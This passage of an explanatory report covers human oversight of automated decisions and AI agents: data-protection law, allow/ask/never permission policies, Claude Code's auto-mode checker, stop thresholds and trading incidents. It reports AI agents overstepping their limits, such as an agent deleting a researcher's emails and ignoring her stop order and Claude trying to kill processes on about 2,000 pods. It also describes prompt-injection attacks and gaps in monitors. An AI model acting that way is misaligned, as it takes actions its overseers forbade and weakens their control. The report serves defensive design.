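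| UK GDPR and ICO draft | Can change the outcome | Understands logic, limits and risks | Weight of profiling matters | Before it takes effect |
| California privacy rules | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | While making the decision |
| California SB 947 | Negative finding bars use of the output | Not specified | System's data or other supporting information | Before using the output |
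| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can reverse an output or stop the system | Understands capacities and limits | Can interpret the output | While the system is in use |

The recruiter has authority, at least on paper, and she acts before the rejection goes out. A training course might give her the competence. But she sees only the score and has no evidence to judge it by, so even an hour for each applicant would not help.

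In the EU the employer should therefore treat the rejections as solely automated, though they may still be lawful. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract. An employer with fewer applications would find that harder to argue, and both would owe applicants the safeguards. In the UK the employer could probably continue without proving such a need, provided that it offers the four safeguards and uses no sensitive data. It would break the law if it used the recruiter's clicks as a reason to offer no safeguards.

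From January 2027, California's privacy rules would cover the rejections because the recruiter considers no other relevant information. SB 947 would not cover them because it does not apply to hiring. But if the same screen produced 600 written warnings a day for warehouse employees, the employer would probably be relying primarily or solely on the system, and nobody would be corroborating its output. At one violation per warning, the penalties would be $300,000 a day.

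The employer can fix the problem by showing the recruiter the application itself and giving her time to read it. At the refund shop's three minutes per case, that takes five recruiters. Where the law permits full automation, the employer can instead admit that the software decides and have its staff review challenges. If 5% of rejected applicants asked for a review, one recruiter could handle the 30 requests in an hour and a half at the same pace, though a proper answer may well take longer.

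### Where sampling is enough

These data protection rules apply to each decision separately. If the recruiter reads 60 of the 600 applications thoroughly, the other 540 people have still received an automated rejection. Checking a sample can reveal that the software is rejecting good candidates, but it doesn't add human involvement to the decisions outside the sample.

An organisation can rely on sampling when no rule requires a person in the individual case, as with most small refunds. In the UK, it can also rely on sampling for significant decisions if it provides the safeguards and the restrictions on sensitive data and recognised legitimate interests don't apply. California similarly lets a business omit an opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified reviewer who can reverse the decision, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 of the AI Act also leaves room for sampling as part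 of monitoring a system in use.

If an EU decision falls under Article 22 and meets none of the exceptions, a person must review it before it takes effect. The same is true in California when an employer dismisses someone mainly because of a system's output, since the notice to the employee must state that a person has already reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The designer therefore has to budget for a person in every such case. None of these laws sets a minimum review time per case, and reviewers often approve decisions they should have stopped, so an organisation could meet every legal test and still miss most of its errors.

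## Writing the rules for what the system may do alone

The law mostly leaves the online shop free to automate small refunds, so the shop has to write its own policy boundary. It must list what the system can do, rate the harm each action could cause, and mark each action *allow* (the system acts alone), *ask* (the case goes to a reviewer) or *never* (the action is forbidden even if a customer or an employee wants it). The shop must also decide which rule takes precedence when two apply and what happens when none does.

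### Listing and rating the actions

The list should describe what each action does, because one software function can have several effects. A function called "update order" might correct a postcode, cancel a delivery or send a parcel to another address, and the shop would want a different rule for each.

A language model can draft the list, but it makes mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a model to sort an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, based on their descriptions. On 100 new tools, the model's label for the main consequence matched the human annotators' label 90% of the time. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each type of action, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Someone who knows the tools should check the list.

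The shop rates each action on four things:

- *Consequence* is the most harm a wrong action could do. A payment with no upper limit rates badly, however small most payments are.
- *Reversibility* is whether the shop could undo the action in practice. It can pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it often can't recover money it wrongly paid.
- *Who is affected* matters because a mistaken $40 refund costs only the shop, while sending one customer's address to another could put someone in danger.
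- *Whether anyone requested it* separates the task from overreach. A customer who claims for a missing coat hasn't asked the agent to cancel the rest of her order.

The system can take an action alone if a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. The rule should be "never" for any action that no ordinary refund could require. The remaining actions are candidates for "ask" if a reviewer has the time and information to judge them. Where the law requires a person to decide, the rule must be "ask" or "never".

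### When two rules apply, or none

Suppose a customer claims $30 for a broken mug and wants the money on a different card from the one she paid with. The amount is small enough to allow, but a new card may mean that someone has taken over her account. The simplest solution is to apply the most restrictive rule. "Never" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow", so the mug claim goes to a reviewer.

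Claude Code's permission rules use the same order, which according to Anthropic applies even when the more permissive rule is more specific. If a company forbids every command that controls its cloud storage, a narrower rule that allows listing the stored files has no effect. Nobody can weaken a ban by adding an exception elsewhere, but a ban that is too broad has to be rewritten. For example, if the shop banned all refunds to a different card, it could not help a customer whose bank had closed the old one, so an "ask" rule is better for those refunds.

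The agent gains new actions whenever someone connects it to another system. If the marketing department gives it access to loyalty points, the refund rules may not mention them. Yan's program prompts the user about any tool without a rule, and Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that blocks any action that would normally need approval. The shop's safest option is to block the unlisted action and send the whole claim to a reviewer, who can finish it by hand. The agent can use loyalty points once someone has written a rule for them.

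### The refund rules

The finished table might look like this. The limits are invented, like the shop.

| Action | Main harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order, the claim and the courier's record | Little, if the data stays inside the shop | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Send the customer a standard reply about the claim | Confusion | Yes, with a correction | Allow |
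| Refund the original card | Shop loses money | Often not | Allow up to $100 per claim; ask above that |
| Refund a customer who has had other refunds | Repeated fraud | Often not | Allow up to $200 per customer in 30 days; ask above that |
| Pay refunds across the whole shop | Large fraud or a software fault | Often not | Allow up to $450,000 a day; hold further payments for a manager |
| Refuse a claim | Customer loses money owed | Yes, if the customer complains | Allow if the returns deadline has passed; otherwise ask |
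| Refund a different card, or the same order twice | Theft or double payment | Often not | Ask |
| Refund more than the customer paid | Shop loses money | Often not | Never |
| Send customer data outside the shop, except to the courier | Loss of privacy | No | Never |
| Delete claim records or change these rules | Nobody can trace or limit later mistakes | Perhaps not | Never |
| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown | Block the action and send the claim to a reviewer |

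Under these rules, a customer's $90 claim would go through if she had received no more than $110 in the past 30 days.

The limits also have to keep the number of cases within what the reviewers can handle. Suppose that on a normal day 350 claims exceed $100, 100 customers exceed their personal limit, 70 refusals need judgement, and 30 claims involve a different card, a repeated order or an unlisted action. That makes 550 cases, which leaves the five reviewers time for 50 random checks. If cutting the $100 limit to $75 sent them another 300 claims, they would fall behind by 250 cases a day.

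Each limit covers a gap left by the others. A customer who made ten false claims of $90 would stay below the limit per claim, but the limit per customer would stop her after two. A gang could avoid that limit by opening thousands of accounts. If it submitted 20,000 false claims of $90 overnight, the shop could lose $1.8 million without any claim or account exceeding its limit. The daily limit would cap the loss at $450,000, and an hourly limit would reduce it further. The shop should also count refunds by card and delivery address, since opening a new account is easy.

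The daily limit needs room above normal spending. If the system usually pays 9,000 claims a day averaging $40 each, it spends $360,000, and a $450,000 limit leaves a 25% margin. The shop would have to raise the limit before the January rush or hold honest customers' refunds.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on each purchase and $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. A check that looks at one purchase at a time can't catch this, however accurate it is, because it doesn't have the total.

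A total can also go out of date between the system's check and its action. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to look at any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software finds $210,000 and approves an automatic quote. It then receives a document showing another $75,000 but doesn't repeat the check. The refund shop could make the same mistake if a customer added a second item after the system approved her claim. It should apply the limits to the final amount, immediately before payment.

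Earlier steps can also remove the evidence that a rule depends on. In a third example, an insurer sends any application with three or more irregularities to a person. One program finds four in an application, but others merge duplicates and dismiss a discrepancy as minor until only one remains. Each correction may be reasonable, but together they keep the application from reaching a person. Kurady and colleagues recommend counting from the original records instead. Their cases are hypothetical, so they show how such failures can happen but not how often.

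Some forbidden results do not depend on a total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

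Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When they used it to block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor also blocked actions when there was too little evidence to judge them, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

Another approach is to forbid combinations of actions. An agent might be allowed to read customer records or send external email, but not to do both in the same session. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a proof that such rules can prevent every forbidden outcome, but only if the policy lists, for each outcome, at least one combination of actions that the outcome requires. The policy's writer still has to identify those combinations, which is the hard part.

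Keeping a history of requests can help a system catch much more abuse than judging each request alone. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a test with 500 requests that were each valid alone but formed an abusive pattern. Rules that kept no history approved all 500. With a running history, the same scoring and thresholds approved two, began escalating after three actions and refused requests after eleven. Because the test was built around abuse, it can't show how often the history would also block an honest customer who has had three parcels go missing.

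### The rules behind Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most approval requests with an automated checker, has a well-documented policy for an agent with far more possible actions. Many of those actions never reach the checker. When Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, a fixed allowlist let the agent read files, search text and use other tools that change nothing. The agent could also edit files inside the project, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to the checker.

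The checker started with more than twenty rules for blocking actions, in four groups: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. For example, the agent could not delete cloud storage in bulk, switch off logging, run code from an unfamiliar project or release software to live users.

Narrow exceptions let ordinary work continue. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces one that lets the agent install software packages already listed in the project's own files, provided it hasn't changed the list during the session. The agent may not install a package whose name it chose itself, because it might pick a malicious package with a name similar to the intended one.

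These defaults change over time. In March the agent could not send changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other programmers build on, but by November Anthropic allowed this by default. An auditor investigating a mistake therefore needs the rules that were in force when it happened.

Anthropic ranks the checker's rules in four levels. Hard blocks come first, and no exception or user request overrides them. The built-in example is sending private data outside, which a user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. Soft blocks come second, and exceptions to them come third. The user's explicit request comes last and can clear a soft block that no exception covers.

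A developer can also override her company's soft block by adding an exception. A company that wants a firm limit has to put it in a separate list of forbidden commands, which Claude Code applies before it runs the checker. This gives the refund shop a reason to decide who may edit each rule, as well as which rule takes precedence. A team leader who can raise the limit per claim should not automatically be able to remove the daily limit.

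A vague request doesn't authorise a destructive act. Claude Code may force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, if a user asks it to "force-push this branch", but not if the user asks it to "clean up the repo". This principle comes from incidents at Anthropic. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy, although the user may only have meant the ones on her own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

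Consent is hard for a model to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. The refund agent would face the same difficulty with a customer who writes "please just sort this out". That message allows the agent to issue a refund under the ordinary rules, but not to cancel the customer's other orders.

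Companies add their own rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both rules are quick to write and cover actions that would be hard to undo.

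### How users' rules grow too broad

People who write rules to escape approval requests tend to allow too much. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of command-line users had written shell rules by June 2026. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is almost the same, but doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. At least about half of the users who wrote rules had permitted nearly everything, and almost all of them had if the figures are shares of all users. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

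A broad rule probably looks reasonable to its author. A programmer tired of approving Python scripts allows them all, but a Python script can also delete or upload files. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends these broad rules so that the commands go to the checker. Narrower rules still apply, but they too can allow a destructive option that the author didn't foresee.

A refund team could make the same mistake if a reviewer approved twenty claims from long-standing customers and then proposed letting the system pay all such customers automatically. Before adopting the rule, the shop should run it on last month's claims to see what it would have paid. It could also give each new exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

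### What happened when users set the rules

Yan tested whether standing rules help people without a software background control an agent. The 113 participants, American residents recruited online in August 2026, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach: it called the airport, bought $12 travel insurance, bought a $25 lounge pass, deleted an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and posted publicly about the trip.

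Participants in one group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose allow, ask or never. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

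| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups still completed the necessary actions at a high rate. The rules reduced the number of requests compared with approving everything, but did not reliably save time.

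The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, who made the final decision on each. The 53.9% therefore measures how often people refused after a referral, and is weak evidence about a checker that can block actions itself.

Most participants who wrote rules put off deciding what the system could do alone. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, while the "allow" rules let through 15. The other 199 overreach actions went to participants for approval, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 that ran.

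This group approved each of the seven actions more often than the others did, and Yan's experiment can't show why. Perhaps some people assumed that an assistant following their rules would ask only about reasonable things. The comparison of approval rates is also uneven, because participants who chose "never" or "allow" for a category received no questions about it. But this group's overall blocking rate, which includes those automatic outcomes, was still the lowest of the three.

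The groups were not fully randomised. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more participants only for the group with standing rules because it was too small. Among the 94 eligible participants from the first stage, that group blocked 25.0 points less than the group that approved everything. The later recruitment therefore doesn't explain the result, although only 16 people in the first stage had written rules.

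The study has other limits. No real money or messages were at stake, the day was short, and people had only four broad categories, which left little room for precise rules. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. Even in the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, and many people might welcome that call even if they hadn't asked for it. Yan's results are better evidence that people avoid firm rules than that they fail to protect themselves.

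Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would cover and how often "ask" would interrupt them. The refund shop has an advantage because it can write its rules from thousands of past claims. Its table also replaces a single rule for "spending money" with limits on the amount, the card and the customer's history, so "ask" is the only sensible choice in fewer cases.

### A sandbox or a model's judgement

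Willison objects to relying on a model to enforce rules, because the same model may reach different decisions in similar cases. He prefers a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. If the sandbox blocks an address, the agent can't connect to it, even if persuasive instructions in a malicious document lead the agent to try.

Yan's tests of the tool-sorting program support the concern about consistency. The shop would most need dependable answers for difficult tools, but when the model classified ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Each of ten clear tools received the same label every time.

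Willison also found a gap in auto mode's rules. They make an exception for packages that a project already lists, so they would not stop an attack if someone had tampered with one of those packages. In August he described another attack, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test, and the download steals data. He wants agents to work without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

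A sandbox limits what an agent can access, but the agent can still act inappropriately within those limits. For example, a refund agent restricted to the shop's payment system could still pay the wrong customer. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands delete the project folder because the agent needs to work there. Anthropic also says sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain because each new capability must be configured. More detailed fixed rules help, and *Sapien* (2026) presents a language for writing them. One such rule lets an agent send money only to people who appear in the past week's transactions, and only in matching amounts. But *Sapien* acknowledges that exact rules can't settle some questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

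Fixed rules can also miss actions they were written to block. A Claude Code rule that forbids commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command with an extra option between the two words, because the rule matches text. A sandbox instead restricts what the command can reach.

Instructions to the agent are even weaker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going after she told it to stop. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states that prompting makes violations less likely but "provides no enforcement when violations occur".

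A designer can use both methods. Anthropic lets users combine auto mode with a sandbox, and Willison objects mainly to using a model as the outer boundary. The shop should enforce its refund limits in the payment system, outside the agent's control, so that any payment over $100 fails unless a reviewer approves it. A model can then judge whether a photograph shows a broken mug. If the model makes a mistake or a customer tricks it, the shop loses at most $100 on that claim.

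## Setting the conditions that stop an agent or a whole system

When the payment system refuses a refund that breaks a rule, the agent that requested it keeps running. It may look for another way to issue the refund, or it may be one of fifty copies making the same mistake on fifty claims. So the shop also needs conditions that end an agent's work on a claim and conditions that halt every copy at once.

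### One action, one run or every copy

A run is an agent's work on one task, here one refund claim. An instance is one running copy of the agent. The shop's stop conditions might look like this, though the limits are invented.

| | One action | One run | Every instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | Second refund on the same order | Three refusals in a row; 40 actions or ten minutes on one claim; any attempt to send customer data outside | $450,000 paid in a day; $30,000 paid in an hour; 12 refused payments in an hour |
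| Who can stop it by hand | The reviewer who has the claim | Any reviewer | Any reviewer or engineer on duty |
| Where the stop takes effect | Payment system | Program that runs the agent | Payment system, which cuts off the agents' access |
| Work left half-finished | None, because the action never ran | A customer paid but not told, or told but not paid | The same, on dozens of claims |
| Who can restart | A reviewer, by approving the payment | A team leader, unless a reviewer finishes the claim by hand | A manager, once an engineer has found the cause |

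Limits on money, actions and time are the easiest to set, because the shop can look up normal values in its records. If a claim usually takes five actions, an agent on its fortieth is probably stuck. A rate limit stops a sudden fault sooner than a daily limit. Suppose a faulty update at midnight makes the agents pay $60,000 an hour, four times the average. The daily limit would halt them after seven and a half hours, and the hourly limit after 30 minutes.

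Unusual patterns are harder to use as triggers. A jump in refunds for one kettle model could mean fraud or a bad batch, so the shop might hold only the claims for that kettle until someone has looked at them.

Stopping should need less authority than restarting. A full halt delays about 375 payments an hour, which is a nuisance, but a serious fault could run for much longer if a junior reviewer has to find a manager before stopping the system.

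The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails ignored her when she told it to stop, and Yan warns that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running. A stop command that is only another message relies on the agent to obey, which it has already failed to do. The shop can instead cut off the agent's access to the payment system, which works whether or not the agent obeys.

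### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a shop's payment system refuses an average of four refund attempts an hour because they break a rule. A much higher number could mean a faulty update or an attack on the shop. The shop must decide how many refusals in one hour should halt every instance of the agent.

If refusals occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

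probability of exactly k refusals = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the average number per hour. To find the chance of 12 or more in an hour, the shop adds up the probabilities for 0 to 11 and subtracts the sum from 1. With λ = 4, the result is 0.000915, or one hour in about 1,093. A system that runs continuously would halt about every 45 days even when nothing was wrong.

If a fault raises the average to 12 an hour, the chance of reaching 12 in any given hour is 0.538. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.538, or just under two hours. Other thresholds give these results:

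| Refusals in an hour that halt the system | Average time between false stops | Average time to stop when the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 | 5 days | 1.3 hours |
| 12 | 45 days | 1.9 hours |
| 14 | 18 months | 3.1 hours |
| 16 | 23 years | 6.4 hours |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

yearly cost = (false stops a year × cost of each) + (faults a year × hours before the stop × cost per hour)

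In this example, a false stop costs the shop $500, and the shop has two faults a year that each cost $5,000 an hour. A threshold of 12 then costs about $22,600 a year. A threshold of 10 costs $48,800, mostly from false stops, and a threshold of 14 costs $31,700, nearly all from faults that run longer. A lower threshold becomes worthwhile if faults cost more per hour.

The 45-day figure assumes that the count restarts at the top of each hour. If the shop instead counts refusals over a rolling 60-minute window, twelve refusals that straddle two clock hours also trigger the stop, and false stops come about every eight days. Raising the threshold to 14 would reduce them to one in about 74 days.

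They also assume a steady rate. If refusals average six an hour by day and two by night, the overall average is still four, but a threshold of 12 would cause a false stop about every four days, nearly always during the day. The shop could set a separate threshold for each period. It should also count affected claims instead of attempts, since ten retries of one refund would otherwise look like ten problems.

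A severe fault should stop the system much faster. At 60 refusals an hour, the twelfth would stop it after about 12 minutes, if the system acts on that refusal immediately instead of waiting for an hourly report. But an agent that wrongly pays $90 claims may never have a payment refused, so the shop still needs its limits on money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had many signs that something was wrong, but none of them stopped its orders. It lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

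Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been met.

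In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and more than four million trades went through. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

The first signs had come before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

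After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so orders kept going out. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The screen's figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. A rule to disconnect after five minutes without a diagnosis would have prevented most of the loss.

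Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which the SEC gives as an example of a missing control. The refund shop can do the same by comparing the money paid out each hour with the claims approved. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it tended to fix only the exact problem that had just occurred. In October 2011, a different system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. It paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 incident (SEC, 2013).

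### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2022, Citigroup's automatic blocks in London stopped most of a mistaken order, but the part that got through was still very large. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the software had substituted a price of −1. The one figure the trader checked on the screen was therefore −58,000,000, which looked right.

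A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
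| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The amount a stop condition can still let through matters more than the share it blocks. The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million.

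The hard blocks limited each order to $2 billion but set no limit on the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block of that kind since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket before it reached the trading system. The London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million on the total, and the warning that morning was that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. The refund shop should hold a payment when a figure is missing, because software can't check whether a total is safe if it can't calculate it.

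Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Every temporary increase in a limit needs an end date, including the shop's increase for its January rush.

The monitoring staff did no better than the trader. The desk that normally monitored these orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake because its own staff were on leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none. It was busy answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes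 after the trader cancelled the order, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm had added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets, cut the limit per order to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

### What European law requires of trading firms

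Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must have a kill function. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, a firm would have to stop all its algorithms to stop a faulty one.

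*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer published by the European Securities and Markets Authority, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures that suits its systems instead of a single switch. But one decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, at once. At Citigroup, the trader noticed a problem at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket, which took until 9:10:30.

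Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who has it at all times, so the firm can stop a trader who doesn't want to stop. The European Commission also requires a firm to set limits on the price, value and number of orders before it puts an algorithm into use. Every year the firm must test that its controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Volume matters because a stop is most likely to be needed when the system is overloaded, as Knight's lagging monitor shows.

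Trading venues need a kill function of their own. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue can cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains duplicates entered by mistake, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The refund shop could make a similar arrangement with its bank, so that the bank can stop payments if the shop's systems fail.

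These rules let firms set most of the numbers, and national regulators have supervised the firms differently. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing to make supervision more consistent in areas such as pre-trade controls and testing. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing is not binding.

### Counting an agent's refusals

Claude Code's auto mode has a stop condition for a single run. When the automated checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If the agent is running without a screen where it can ask someone, Anthropic ends the process.

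Ending the run at the first block would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, according to Anthropic. An agent can usually find another route, so a mistaken block normally leads to one retry. With the checker's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless things would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Mistaken blocks may come in clusters, though, as when the checker wrongly blocks an action that the task requires. The limit of three blocks in a row then brings in a person, who can confirm that the action is needed.

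The counter cannot catch a dangerous action that the checker allows. In a test on 52 real cases of overreach, the checker missed 17%. At that rate, if an agent made three dangerous attempts and the checker's mistakes were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one action ran before the counter reached three. An agent may well repeat the same kind of attempt, and the checker's answers would then be more alike than this calculation assumes.

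The shop should therefore give more weight to serious attempts. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The checker flagged the commands before they ran. Waiting for two more attempts like that before stopping the agent makes little sense. Under the shop's table, the first attempt to send customer data outside ends the run, but an agent that proposes a refund a few dollars too large can try again.

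A harmful series of permitted actions also produces no refusals. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a control system should judge the agent's plan before the first action and keep track of what it has done since. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the system can then pause the agent, send the case to a person, change the proposed action, wait for a condition, undo earlier steps or take away some of the agent's permissions. Taking away a permission could enforce a ban on combining two actions while letting the run continue. Tallam tested the part of the system that makes these decisions but not a complete system with a working agent, so there is still no evidence that the design stops harm in practice.

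### Work left half-finished

A stop can cause harm if it comes at the wrong moment. Suppose the shop halts every instance just after an agent has paid for the missing coat but before it has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it finds the claim still marked unpaid and pays it again.

Tallam uses the term "action commit" for the moment when an action takes effect outside the system. The system can drop an action until that moment, but afterwards someone has to compensate for it, for instance by asking the customer to return the money. Some actions, such as the shop sending an email, have no remedy. Trading kill functions have the same limit because they cancel only unexecuted orders. Citigroup's cancellation didn't reverse the $1.4 billion of share sales that had already gone through.

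Tallam recommends saving three things just before the commit: the exact content of the action, the state of the run, and a unique reference for the action. If the agent sends the coat payment again with the same reference, the payment system can detect the duplicate and reject it.

The shop should also separate stopping payments from stopping everything else. During a halt, the payment system would reject new refunds at once, but each agent could take a few more seconds to record the refunds it had already paid. This is only safe if the fault doesn't affect the records, so the engineer on duty also needs a way to cut off all access immediately.

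### Deciding when to restart

The shop should find the cause of the stop and test the repair on a copy of the system before restarting. Knight's attempt to repair a live system spread the fault from one server to eight. If the engineers can't find the cause, the manager can have reviewers handle the most urgent claims by hand.

Someone also has to compare the payments that left the bank with the claims marked as paid. Any claim where the two disagree should go to a reviewer instead of back to an agent. This check may take minutes after a false stop, but skipping it whenever an alarm is probably false would remove the protection when an alarm is real.

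The person who approves the restart has to understand the alert and have the authority to refuse. At Citigroup, the staff of the desk with authority to release suspended orders were away, and the desk covering for them didn't normally monitor those suspensions. The shop should name a deputy for each shift. The agent should not be able to restart a run or reset a counter, and neither should an automatic timer while the cause is unknown.

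A system needs tighter limits than usual in the first hours after a restart. The European Commission wants trading firms to introduce an algorithm with cautious limits on the number and value of its orders and to watch it more closely. The shop could likewise restart one instance and check its first 20 payments before restarting the others.

The backlog from a halt can trigger another one. After a four-hour halt, about 1,500 payments worth $60,000 are waiting. If the agents sent them all at once, they would exceed the hourly limit of $30,000 and halt again. At one and a half times the normal pace, the agents would pay $22,500 an hour and clear the backlog in eight hours while also handling new payments.

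## Choosing which cases go to a person

On a normal day, the shop's five reviewers have time for 600 of the 10,000 claims. The policy boundary already sends them 550, mostly because the amount is large. But a $120 claim for a parcel the courier admits losing takes the same three minutes to review as a $120 claim with no evidence. The shop would stop more mistakes if it also chose cases by estimating how likely each decision is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost.

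### When a review is worth its cost

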